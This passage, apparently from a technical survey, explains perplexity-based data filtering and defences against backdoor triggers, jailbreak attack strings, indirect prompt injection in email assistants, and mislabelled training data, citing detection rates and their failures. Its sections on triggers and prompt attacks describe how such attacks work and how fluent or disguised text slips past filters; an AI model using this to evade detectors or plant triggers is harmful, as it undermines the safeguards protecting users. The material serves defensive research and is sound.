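The low-perplexity band was best in CCNet and worst in the later work, and the scoring model's training data may be part of the reason. Ankner and colleagues point out that perplexity under a model trained on a curated corpus measures how closely a page resembles that corpus, whereas perplexity under a model trained on a sample of the corpus being filtered measures something closer to difficulty. Text that is easy to predict may be clean and still teach a new model little. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Marion and colleagues got their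 best results from the middle band even with a scoring model trained on Wikipedia. Both later studies also began with text that had passed other filters, which had probably already removed much of the worst garble.

### Bad text at both ends

Both tails of the perplexity distribution contain text that most developers would want to remove. Garbled characters and random strings score high, while repetitive boilerplate often scores low, for the reason given in the previous section. A filter that removes only high-scoring text will keep this low-scoring boilerplate.

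Boilerplate can also score high. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, scored 3 million documents from FineWeb, a public web corpus, with a 3-billion-parameter model. The third with the highest loss more often contained directory listings, templated pages and fragments of advertising. One example gives the address and identification codes of an Indian bank branch, followed by an advertisement for credit. A model can predict the layout of such a page but not the codes. Coherent prose, such as a report of a basketball game, was more common in the third with the lowest loss. Guo and colleagues print only four examples and do not count each kind of page, so their results do not show how much boilerplate scores high.

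Keeping only text with mid-range perplexity is a reasonable way to remove bad text at both extremes, but it also removes good text that is unusually easy or hard to predict.

### The loss of valid rare text

The best-documented losses are of code and scientific writing. When Ankner and colleagues kept the higher-perplexity half of the Pile, the shares of PubMed Central (medical papers), ArXiv (scientific preprints) and GitHub (code) each fell by at least a factor of three, while the shares of two general web sources nearly doubled. The filter removed the papers and code because they were too predictable, whereas specialist forums had high perplexity in CCNet. So the perplexity of specialist text depends on the scoring model. Jargon is hard to predict for a model trained only on Wikipedia, but code and papers are full of regular patterns that a model can learn from a corpus containing many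 of them.

Such losses can reduce a model's abilities. In Ankner and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, the score for symbolic problem solving (skills such as arithmetic and following formal rules) fell from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 on Dolma, although the overall averages rose.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, found a larger drop. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on Dolma, which is 13.4% code, with and without a filter that discarded the half of the text whose perplexity was furthest from the median. Filtering raised the average score over five kinds of task from 5.78 to 8.22, but lowered the score for symbolic problem solving from 13.22 to 7.91. The filter removed both high- and low-perplexity text, so it is unclear which held the useful material.

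Perplexity filtering seems to harm code mainly because code is a minority of the text in a mixed corpus. When Seo and colleagues used a corpus of almost entirely GitHub files, the same kind of filter raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on symbolic tasks from 9.51 to 11.21. It made little difference for a 137-million-parameter model, which averaged 10.15 without filtering and 9.82 with it.

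There is much less evidence about dialects. The speech-like blog comments in CCNet's tail suggest that a filter trained on Wikipedia would remove a lot of writing in non-standard varieties of a language, but Wenzek and colleagues did not measure this.

### Replacing the language model with token counts

Seo and colleagues also proposed a filter that needs no language model. It uses only each token's prior, meaning its share of all the tokens in the corpus:

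p(x) = (occurrences of x) / (total number of tokens)

For each document they calculate two statistics:

μ = the mean of log p(x) over the document's tokens

σ = the standard deviation of p(x) over the document's tokens

and discard the documents whose μ or σ is furthest from the corpus median. The idea comes from linguistics. Function words such as "the" and "is" are very common, content words such as "president" are much rarer, and well-formed sentences mix the two in a fairly steady proportion.

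In a simplified case, half of an ordinary document's tokens have a prior of 0.02 and the other half a prior of 0.0001, so μ is −6.6 and σ is 0.010. A list of nouns, all with a prior of 0.0001, has a μ of −9.2 and a σ of 0. A page of only line breaks, each with a prior of 0.03, has a μ of −3.5 and a σ of 0. Both stand out from the ordinary document, the list with a lower μ and the line breaks with a higher one.

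Filtering by token counts is much faster than filtering by perplexity. For a corpus of about 6 billion tokens, the perplexity filter took 216 GPU-hours, or 27 hours on eight GPUs, mostly to train the scoring model. Counting tokens took 15 minutes, which is about 108 times faster in elapsed time. Seo and colleagues report a speedup of over 1,000 times, but they compare GPU-hours with elapsed time. Counting tokens in only 1% of the corpus flagged nearly the same documents.

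It also gave better models on average. The scores below are for models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on Dolma, again corrected for chance:

| Tasks | No filter | Perplexity | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
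| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Average | 5.78 | 8.22 | 9.20 |

Token counts beat perplexity only on language understanding and symbolic problem solving, and perplexity is slightly ahead on the other three. So token counts probably do better overall in large part because they discard less code. Adding GitHub files to the text used for counting, which makes code tokens look more common, raised the symbolic score further to 12.22 and the average to 9.48.

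Both μ and σ ignore word order, so shuffling a document's words would leave them unchanged but sharply raise its perplexity. Seo and colleagues accept that their filter cannot catch nonsense with a normal balance of common and rare words. If it still does as well as perplexity, most of the benefit of filtering Dolma must come from removing pages with an abnormal vocabulary, and little from the finer distinctions a language model can make. Token counts would not be a substitute for perplexity in finding scrambled sentences or wrong answers.

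The filter can also flag most of the text in a language that is rare in the corpus. Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into an English corpus and flagged the 10% of documents with the most extreme values of μ. At 1 Chinese token per 100 English ones, nearly all the Chinese text was flagged. Above 20 per 100, the share fell to about 10%, as expected by chance. For Turkish, it fell from 50% at 1 per 100 to 20% at 20 per 100. Seo and colleagues regard removing rare languages as a strength because a model can learn little from a few scattered pages in another language, but it is a fault for anyone who wants to preserve a small language. This filter uses token counts, but a scoring model that has seen little Chinese would presumably find Chinese text hard to predict too.

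An occasional rare word has much less effect. Seo and colleagues inserted made-up terms into ordinary 512-token passages. With six terms, all the passages stayed within the middle half of the distribution, compared with 91% with eight terms and 67% with nine. A technical article with a few unfamiliar names is therefore fairly safe, at least if the rest of its vocabulary is ordinary.

Perplexity is now one of several ways to clean web text. According to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), FineWeb relies mainly on hand-written rules, and its offshoot FineWeb-Edu selects pages based on how a language model rates their quality.

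### How much harm random noise does

How aggressively to filter depends on what the noise would do if it stayed in. Guo and colleagues measured this by replacing a share of the training sequences with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They trained models of 160 million parameters on C4, a fairly clean web corpus, and tested them on clean text:

| Share of random sequences | Average token loss | Perplexity |
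|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 37.6 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 38.8 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 41.2 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 45.5 |

Even when half of the training data was noise, perplexity rose by only 21%. Much of this rise may have come from training on less real text, since every model trained for 10,000 steps and the one with 50% noise therefore got half as much real text as the clean model. When Guo and colleagues trained with 50% noise for 20,000 steps, which restored the amount of real text, the loss was 3.656, close to the clean model's 3.627. The comparison is rough because the longer run also used a different learning-rate schedule, but it suggests that random noise mainly wastes computation.

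The effect was larger on some other tests. For models with 1 billion parameters, 15% noise raised perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, from 113.7 to 159.7. Accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%.

Sequences of random tokens are the easiest corruption to find with perplexity, and these results don't show how much harm fluent, deliberately planted documents would do. For accidental garble, though, they suggest that a developer can let some through to keep rare text. This matters most when text is scarce, because a stricter filter leaves less of it and the model has to train on the same pages more often. In experiments by Ankner and colleagues, discarding half of the corpus helped only when training would have taken no more than two passes over the full corpus, or four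 over the remaining half.

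## Finding inserted triggers and attack strings

Scoring a whole document works for pages that are bad throughout, but a planted trigger may be a single word in an otherwise intact text, which barely changes the average loss of a long review. A detector therefore has to examine smaller parts of the text. It can delete each word in turn and measure how far the perplexity of the rest falls, or score the text in short windows and keep the highest perplexity. Researchers have mostly used word deletion to find triggers and windows to find attack strings in prompts.

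### Deleting one word at a time

A film-review classifier with a planted trigger might label most reviews correctly but call any review containing the meaningless word "cf" positive. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for such words by testing whether a sentence becomes more fluent without them:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence with GPT-2.
2. Delete word i and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. Do this for every word.
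3. Give each word the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. Remove every word whose score exceeds a threshold, and pass the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

They set the threshold as low as they can without hurting the classifier's accuracy on clean validation sentences.

One of their examples is "I really love cf this 3D movie". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each word is one token and the losses are 3.0, 3.5, 2.5, 11.0, 5.0, 6.0 and 1.5. Deleting "cf" removes its loss of 11.0 and lowers the loss of "this" from 5.0 to 2.0, because "this" is easier to predict after "love" than after "cf". For simplicity, deleting any other word leaves the remaining losses unchanged.

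| Word deleted | Total loss | Tokens left | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 7 | 103.8 | |
| "cf" | 18.5 | 6 | 21.8 | 82.0 |
| "3D" | 26.5 | 6 | 82.8 | 21.0 |
| "really" | 29.0 | 6 | 125.6 | −21.8 |

Any threshold between 21 and 82 removes only the trigger. "3D" is harder to predict than the average word in the sentence, so it gets a positive score and a threshold of 0 would remove it too. Deleting a predictable word like "really" raises the average loss, so that word gets a negative score.

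ONION compares each sentence with shortened copies of itself, so an unusual topic or style matters less than it does for a plain perplexity threshold. In the first section's simple model, word deletion lowers σ, the natural variation between clean examples. Length still matters, though, because both perplexities are averages over the whole text. If the same trigger appeared in a 200-token review with the same average loss as the clean sentence, deleting it would lower the perplexity by only about 1.2.

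### How well it removes rare words

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. They measured the attack success rate, which is how often the classifier assigns the attacker's chosen label to text containing a trigger. On average across the attacks and classifiers, ONION lowered this rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by 0.99 points.

In one test, BERT classified film-review sentences that each contained one rare trigger word. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of the 912 sentences (76%), and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 38%. The attack always succeeded when the trigger remained, and it succeeded 18% of the time when the trigger was removed. Some of that 18% is probably ordinary error, since the classifier was only about 91% accurate on clean sentences.

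Only 56% of the words that ONION removed from the poisoned sentences were triggers. Most of the others were rare words, but losing them did little harm. For example, one review said that Arnold's "jump from little screen to big" would leave frowns on more than a few faces. ONION removed the trigger "mn" and the word "screen", which did not change the review's verdict. Removing a misspelled word could do more harm. ONION would probably remove "goodd", the word that gives the reviewer's opinion, from "This film is goodd", an example in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. ONION left 71% of clean sentences unchanged.

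ONION often did better against common trigger words than rare ones, even though common words might seem easier to hide. In the news experiments, which inserted five trigger words into each text, it cut the attack success rate on BERT from 100% to 52% with rare words, and to about 13% with words of middle or high frequency. Perhaps a single surviving rare word is enough to set off the attack, whereas common words also appear in clean text, so the classifier learns to react only when several occur together.

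Cleaning the training data worked even better against rare-word triggers than cleaning the classifier's inputs. When Qi and colleagues removed suspicious words from the film-review training set before training BERT, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 13%. ONION can evidently miss some of the triggers in a training set and still leave too few for the classifier to learn the association reliably.

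The threshold strongly affects how much clean accuracy the method loses. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, used a simplified version that needs no validation data and removes any word whose deletion lowers the perplexity at all, which amounts to a threshold of 0. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points on film reviews and 5.0 points on hate speech, compared with about one point for the tuned version. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses ONION as a baseline with the same threshold. Flagging a whole text whenever any word exceeds that threshold will probably flag a large share of clean text.

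Xu and colleagues first tested filtering on short phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay", which happened to mislead the models even though nobody had planted them. Filtering lowered the phrases' success rate on film reviews from 26–63% to 8–19%. It was much less effective against planted rare words, which still succeeded on 80% of film reviews and 88% of hate-speech examples.

This looks inconsistent with Qi and colleagues' results on rare words, but part of the difference may come from how Xu and colleagues count success. They tried six triggers on each example and counted the attack as successful if any of them changed the prediction. If only three of the six could change a given prediction, and the filter removed each independently with probability 0.75, at least one would survive in 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of cases. A filter that catches most individual triggers may therefore offer little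 protection against an attacker who can try several.

### Triggers longer than one word

Deleting one word at a time works less well when the trigger has several parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, reran ONION with thresholds that flagged 5% of clean validation texts. The table gives the share of poisoned texts that it missed:

| Trigger | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Full film reviews (IMDB) | Tweets |
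|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 17.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| Two rare words (RIPPLES attack) | 45.9% | 6.8% | 66.1% |
| Two rare words (LWP attack) | 41.3% | 22.8% | 85.2% |
| A whole sentence | 100.0% | 81.4% | 100.0% |

If a trigger consists of two rare words, deleting one leaves the other in place, so the perplexity falls less than it would with a single rare word. An inserted sentence is even harder to detect by deleting words because it is fluent. For example, deleting "watched" from the trigger "I watched this 3D movie" leaves "I this 3D movie", which is less fluent, so the perplexity may well rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that removing a single word from a text with such a trigger hardly changes its perplexity.

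ONION also did little to clean training data when the trigger was an inserted sentence. In Qi and colleagues' test on film reviews with BERT, it lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 97%. They explain that ONION usually removes only some words of the trigger sentence, so the classifier learns the remaining words as the trigger. Discarding the whole example would avoid this but would lose more clean data.

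A detector can also search for combinations of words to delete. Qi and colleagues tried this with a genetic algorithm, which starts from many shortened versions of a text and repeatedly recombines the ones with the lowest perplexity. Against inserted sentences in offensive tweets, it lowered the attack success rate on BERT by 84 points, compared with 41 for ordinary ONION. The figures were 91 and 63 for news, and only 29 and 24 for film reviews. The search was much slower and removed more of the useful words. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 to 5.7 points across the three datasets, compared with 1.1 to 1.9 for ONION. Qi and colleagues preferred ONION overall, but their results suggest that its failure on sentence triggers comes partly from testing each word alone rather than from perplexity itself.

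Some triggers have no inserted words to delete. In a syntactic attack, for example, the attacker paraphrases ordinary text into a particular sentence structure, which acts as the trigger. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), changes in perplexity do not reveal such a trigger. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that a trigger based on emotional style still worked at least 98% of the time after ONION cleaned the text. A later section covers poisoned text that contains no odd string.

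Long texts are also difficult. ONION runs GPT-2 once for every word, so it takes more time on longer texts. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of 1.52 seconds per text and found that ONION could not protect a classifier of full IMDB reviews at all. But Chen and colleagues missed only 12.8% of single rare words in the same kind of review. They set a separate threshold for each dataset, which probably matters a lot when a trigger changes the perplexity of a long text by only a point or two.

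A survey by Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, says that perplexity-based detection takes little computation and needs no access to the poisoned model. It says that methods that alter the input and watch how the model's prediction changes are generally more accurate but take more computation. Chen and colleagues' results support this only in part. Averaged over six attacks on film-review sentences, one such method missed 9.3% of poisoned texts and another missed 77.4%, while the perplexity-based ONION missed 39.5%. Their own method, which uses embedding distances within the classifier, missed 0.5%, so it is a better option than perplexity for someone with access to the classifier, at least against these attacks.

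### Attack strings in prompts

Automatic searches produce attack strings much longer than "cf", typically around 20 tokens. The request before the string may not be much longer, so even the perplexity of the whole prompt should rise sharply.

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with attack strings and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt they considered a real attack was above 200. The prompts they did not consider real attacks still had the search's starting string, a row of 20 exclamation marks. Their perplexity was below 18, another case of repetition making odd text look normal. These prompts did not get past the chatbot's refusals in the tests, so missing them does no harm.

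Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including conversations, reading-comprehension questions and requests for code. Most had low perplexity, but some scored ten times higher than the attack strings, and many of these were very short. A message like "continue" or "yes" makes sense in a conversation but has no context when a detector scores it alone. If the message is a single token, its perplexity is undefined because GPT-2 has no earlier token to predict it from.

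Length helps to distinguish attack prompts from ordinary prompts with high perplexity, because an attack prompt contains a full request and a long string, while the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexities tend to be short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on only a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They evaluated it by the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall and gives recall more weight.

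| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set. Its F2 score was 99.1%, which at that recall implies a precision above 99%, so it raised almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts. But it caught none of the 23 human-written attacks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

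The success on machine-generated strings also depends on the test set. All the attacks came from one program with its default settings, so they had similar lengths, and the classifier may have partly learned to recognize that length. The ordinary prompts came from existing datasets rather than real chatbot traffic. Alon and Kamfonas say that more representative data would be better.

### Scoring prompts in short windows

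When the text around an attack string is long, the average over the whole text is less useful. Suppose a 500-token email contains a 20-token attack string with an average loss of 9 per token, and the rest of the email has an average loss of 3. The perplexity of the whole email is 25.5, compared with 20.1 without the string, and many clean emails differ from each other by more than that. But a 10-token window inside the string has a perplexity of about 8,100.

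Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of scoring in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Their windowed filter cuts the prompt into consecutive blocks of 10 tokens and flags it if any block scores above the threshold. A 20-token string completely fills at least one block, wherever it begins. They set each filter's threshold to the highest score it gave in a set of harmful requests without attack strings, so neither filter flagged any request in that set.

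With five open chat models of 6 or 7 billion parameters, the windowed filter caught every prompt that contained an optimised string. The whole-prompt filter did the same with four of the models and missed 1% of these prompts with the fifth. Windows made little difference here because the requests were short, so the string made up much of the prompt.

Jain and colleagues then ran both filters on ordinary instructions from a benchmark called AlpacaEval. The false-positive rates were:

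| Model | Whole prompt | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the average windowed filter would flag about 89 ordinary prompts for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting so many harmless queries untenable. They suggest using the filter to choose which prompts need further treatment, such as paraphrasing by another model, or to help identify users who repeatedly send suspicious prompts.

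The thresholds may account for some of these false alarms, because the harmful requests used to set them were probably more uniform than the AlpacaEval instructions, which cover many kinds of task. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that whole-prompt perplexity under Llama-3.2-1B, a small modern model, separated real user queries almost perfectly from 128 optimised strings. These strings were "fingerprints", secret queries whose answers identify a particular model, but they came from a search much like the one that produced the attack strings.

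A detector that scores each text by its highest-perplexity window is more likely to flag long clean texts, because they have more windows that could be unusual by chance. If 0.1% of clean 10-token windows exceed the threshold, and windows are independent, the detector will flag 4.9% of clean 500-token texts and 39% of clean 5,000-token ones. A threshold set on short prompts therefore needs to be reset for long documents.

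### Google's test on Gemini

An assistant that reads a user's email faces a different risk, called indirect prompt injection. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to, say, forward private information, and the assistant may follow them when it summarises the inbox. The defender knows which part of the prompt came from outside and can measure the perplexity of that part alone.

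Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, using harmless emails to set the threshold. The filter caught 75% of the unreadable strings that one search method produced to attack Gemini 1.5 Flash, without flagging any harmless email, and 68% of those it produced to attack Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers attacked Gemini 1.5 Pro with strings that the same method had optimised against a smaller model, Gemma 2, the filter caught 90% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

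These detection rates are lower than those of Jain and colleagues, but so are the false-positive rates. The strings also came from a different search and had to work inside an email. Of the window sizes Google tried, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0% and 90.5% at 0.5%. A longer window averages out harmless bursts of high perplexity, such as a web address, but also dilutes very short attack strings.

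The filter did poorly against attacks written in readable language, as Google had expected. A readable instruction to forward an email looks much like something a colleague might write. The report gives no detection rates for these attacks, but the result is consistent with that of Alon and Kamfonas, who missed 23 hand-written prompts.

Attackers who know about a perplexity filter can often write text that passes it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls low perplexity a de facto constraint on attacks.

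### Perplexity as one check among several

Recent defences often keep a perplexity filter for unreadable strings and add something else for fluent text. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, protect shopping and search assistants in which a language model ranks products or web pages. A seller can move a product up the ranking by adding persuasive text to its listing, such as invented customer stories. Their system has three checks and demotes a listing if any one of them raises an alarm:

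- A language model judges how strongly the text uses five persuasion techniques.
- GPT-2 computes windowed perplexity in blocks of 10 tokens.
- A third check looks for listings that are stuffed with search terms or otherwise exaggerate their relevance.

Windowed perplexity alone caught 2.8% and 5.4% of attacks using two kinds of fluent manipulation, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. The complete system caught 89.6% and 96.2% with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, and nearly all of these detections came from the judge of persuasion. A simple length limit had an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.664 for perplexity, because the manipulated listings were so long. That advantage disappeared when Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to a normal length.

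Perplexity was more useful on 1,776 strings that another research group had optimised to promote products. The judge flagged none of them because they contained no persuasion. Perplexity separated them from honest product descriptions with an AUROC of 0.92, but the filter caught only 22%. Yu and colleagues had set its threshold at 20,000 using their own listings. On the new collection, a threshold of about 8,757 would have given a false-positive rate of 1% and caught between 23% and 63% of the strings, depending on the model they came from. The high AUROC did not make the filter effective in a new setting. The thresholds also show how unusual the worst 10 tokens of an honest listing can be.

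A different approach is to ask whether the text stays unusual. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that fluent attack strings can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts, and that a single spike in a window does not show that a string has been added. They use the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token before seeing it. The developer's fixed instructions at the start of the prompt provide the normal level. The detector then keeps a running total of the form

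Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

where zₜ is how many standard deviations the entropy at token t lies above normal, and k is a small allowance. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. With k = 0.5 and a limit of 5, one token with z = 3 raises the total to 2.5, and five normal tokens bring it back to 0. A run of tokens with z = 1 adds 0.5 each time and passes the limit at the eleventh token. This makes the method less sensitive to an isolated name or number than a filter that keeps the single worst window.

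A defense can also try to locate the attack string instead of rejecting the whole prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses each token's probability and context to decide which tokens belong to an attack. A system could then remove those tokens and answer the rest of the request, much as ONION removes triggers.

### Counting characters per token

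Some disguised text is easy to recognise without running a language model at all. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use only the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Common tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that are frequent in ordinary text. A common word therefore usually becomes one token, while a word in cipher breaks into several short ones. Their score is

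characters per token = (number of characters) / (number of tokens)

and a low value is suspicious. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After replacing each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

Zychlinski and Kainan applied five disguises to about 20,000 English prompts: this letter shift, reversed text, numbers in place of letters, and the computer encodings Base64 and binary. The score separated disguised prompts from ordinary ones with at least 99.1% accuracy for every disguise, using thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 depending on the tokenizer. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens. They look for disguised passages inside normal text by moving a short window along the prompt, as with windowed perplexity.

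On the same prompts, perplexity under three small modern models did not clearly separate the two groups. Binary text suggests why. If each digit is a token and the model assigns nearly all the probability to 0 and 1, perplexity can be close to 2 even though no person could read the text. Characters per token would be close to 1, far below the threshold.

Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so a plain threshold on that ratio would flag ordinary prompts in those languages. Zychlinski and Kainan first identify such languages with a second, mainly English tokenizer, which breaks many non-Latin characters into fragments in a recognisable way. They then apply the threshold.

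They did not test the method on optimised attack strings, where it may do much worse. The unreadable example in Google's report includes the sequence "Youtube ascent Finale Implementation". These are ordinary words in a senseless order, and a tokenizer may well give each a single long token. Perplexity should be high for this string because it depends on the order of the tokens, which a count of characters ignores.

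## Telling hard training examples from mislabelled ones

A wrong label doesn't change the text the way a trigger or an attack string does, so finding one requires scoring the label given the text. A classifier's loss on a training example is such a score, calculated like the token loss but with the recorded label in place of the next token. If a film review is labelled "negative" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91.

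A review can have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because the label is right but the review is hard to classify, for instance if it is sarcastic. A filter that discards every high-loss example removes both the mislabelled reviews and the hard ones.

### The small-loss assumption

Most attempts to tell hard examples from mislabelled ones rely on the order in which networks learn. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) found that they can memorise pure noise but tend to learn simple patterns first. A pattern such as "brilliant" meaning a positive review fits thousands of examples. A mislabelled review usually fits no such pattern, so the network has to memorise it individually, which takes longer. The small-loss assumption is that examples with a low loss early in training probably have the right label. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this assumption a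 cornerstone of methods for learning from noisy labels.

A basic filter works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data for a few epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training set).
2. Rank the examples by loss and keep a fixed share with the lowest losses.
3. Train for another epoch on those examples only.
4. Rank the full set again and repeat.

The network can reinforce its early mistakes, because the examples it keeps determine what it learns next. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) warns that these errors can accumulate, particularly with ambiguous examples. Co-teaching tries to prevent this by training two networks from different starting weights, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other. According to *From Noisy Prediction to True Label* (2022), the two networks gradually come to agree, which makes the second network less useful. A variant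 that trains only on examples where the networks disagree keeps very few examples when many labels are wrong.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) derives when correctly labelled examples should have lower loss than mislabelled ones. Let T(i, j) be the probability that annotators give the label j to an example whose true label is i. An ideal network trained on unlimited noisy data learns these probabilities, so its loss on an example with true label i and recorded label j is −log T(i, j). Suppose annotators label 90% of positive reviews and 20% of negative reviews as positive. Among the reviews labelled positive, the correct ones then have a loss of 0.11 and the wrong ones a loss of 1.61. Correct examples have a lower loss than wrong ones with the same recorded label if each T(i, i) is the largest entry in both its row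 and its column of the matrix T.

Comparing losses may fail to identify mislabelled examples when the examples have different recorded labels. Suppose annotators label only 40% of sarcastic posts as sarcastic, and label 45% of anxious posts as neutral. If a model learns these rates, a correctly labelled sarcastic post has a loss of 0.92 and an anxious post wrongly labelled neutral has a loss of 0.80. Any single cut-off that discards the mislabelled post would also discard the correctly labelled one. Gui and colleagues therefore rank examples separately for each label. They also average each example's loss over training, since losses fluctuate from one epoch to the next.

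This theory leaves out hard examples. It assumes that the chance of an annotation error depends only on the true class, and that an ideal network identifies the true class of every example. Real annotators probably make many of their mistakes on the same examples that are hard for a network.

Filtering by loss can also miss systematic mistakes. *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that when most wrong labels come from a few classes, they share patterns that a network learns quickly. If annotators regularly label sarcastic praise as positive, the network may learn to do the same, and those examples will then pass the filter with a low loss.

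### Scoring before the network memorises the errors

Even when the assumption holds, the loss is most useful for a limited time during training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two pretrained image networks further on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by people. In its noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After two epochs, the loss separated right labels from wrong ones well. After 40 epochs, the networks predicted at least 99% of the wrong labels, so flagging examples where the prediction differed from the label found at most 1% of the errors. The AUROC of the loss had also fallen to roughly 0.75.

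Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using an example's gradient, which describes how training on the example would change each weight. Memorising a wrong label shrinks the gradient but leaves much of its pattern. They compare the pattern with the average for each class, relabel the example as the closest other class, and flag it if the new label fits better. On the same fully trained networks, scoring examples by this pattern gave an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, and the rule flagged 61 to 72% of the wrong labels with a precision of at least 97%. The method also outperformed other scores based on the final model in all nine of their text tests. If a copy of the network from early in training is available, its loss works nearly as well.

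A score measured too early in training can also fail to identify mislabelled examples. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracked the entropy of a network's predictions and found similar values for correctly labelled and mislabelled images at the start of training. Entropy then fell steadily for the correctly labelled images and stayed high for the mislabelled ones, but it could not reliably distinguish mislabelled images from hard images with the right label. Whether the prediction matched the label was more informative. Predictions nearly always matched the labels of easy images, sometimes matched those of hard ones, and persistently differed from those of mislabelled ones.

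A perplexity detector avoids this problem if it uses a pretrained language model that has never trained on the examples, because that model cannot have memorised their wrong answers. However, the detector produces only one score per example, with no record of how the score changed during training.

### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use that record to map a dataset. They train a classifier for E epochs and note the probability pₑ that it gives to the recorded label y of each example x after epoch e. Two statistics give the example's position on the map:

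confidence μ = (1/E) × Σ pₑ(y | x)

variability σ = √[ (1/E) × Σ (pₑ(y | x) − μ)² ]

Confidence here refers to the recorded label, whereas the classifier confidence in the second section refers to whichever label the model thinks most likely. With invented probabilities for five epochs, the three main regions of the map look like this:

| Region | Probability of the recorded label | Confidence | Variability |
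|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The hard-to-learn region contains many labelling errors. One is in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense. The sentence says that Jason, unlike Joel, got into financial trouble because someone managed their fortune poorly. That person should be Jason, but the recorded answer is Joel.

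To test whether confidence reveals mislabelled examples, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained the classifier. Confidence fell on the altered examples, and a simple detector using only confidence separated them perfectly from clean ones in a balanced test. This test was easier than the real task because they had altered only easy-to-learn examples, so it included no mislabelled hard ones.

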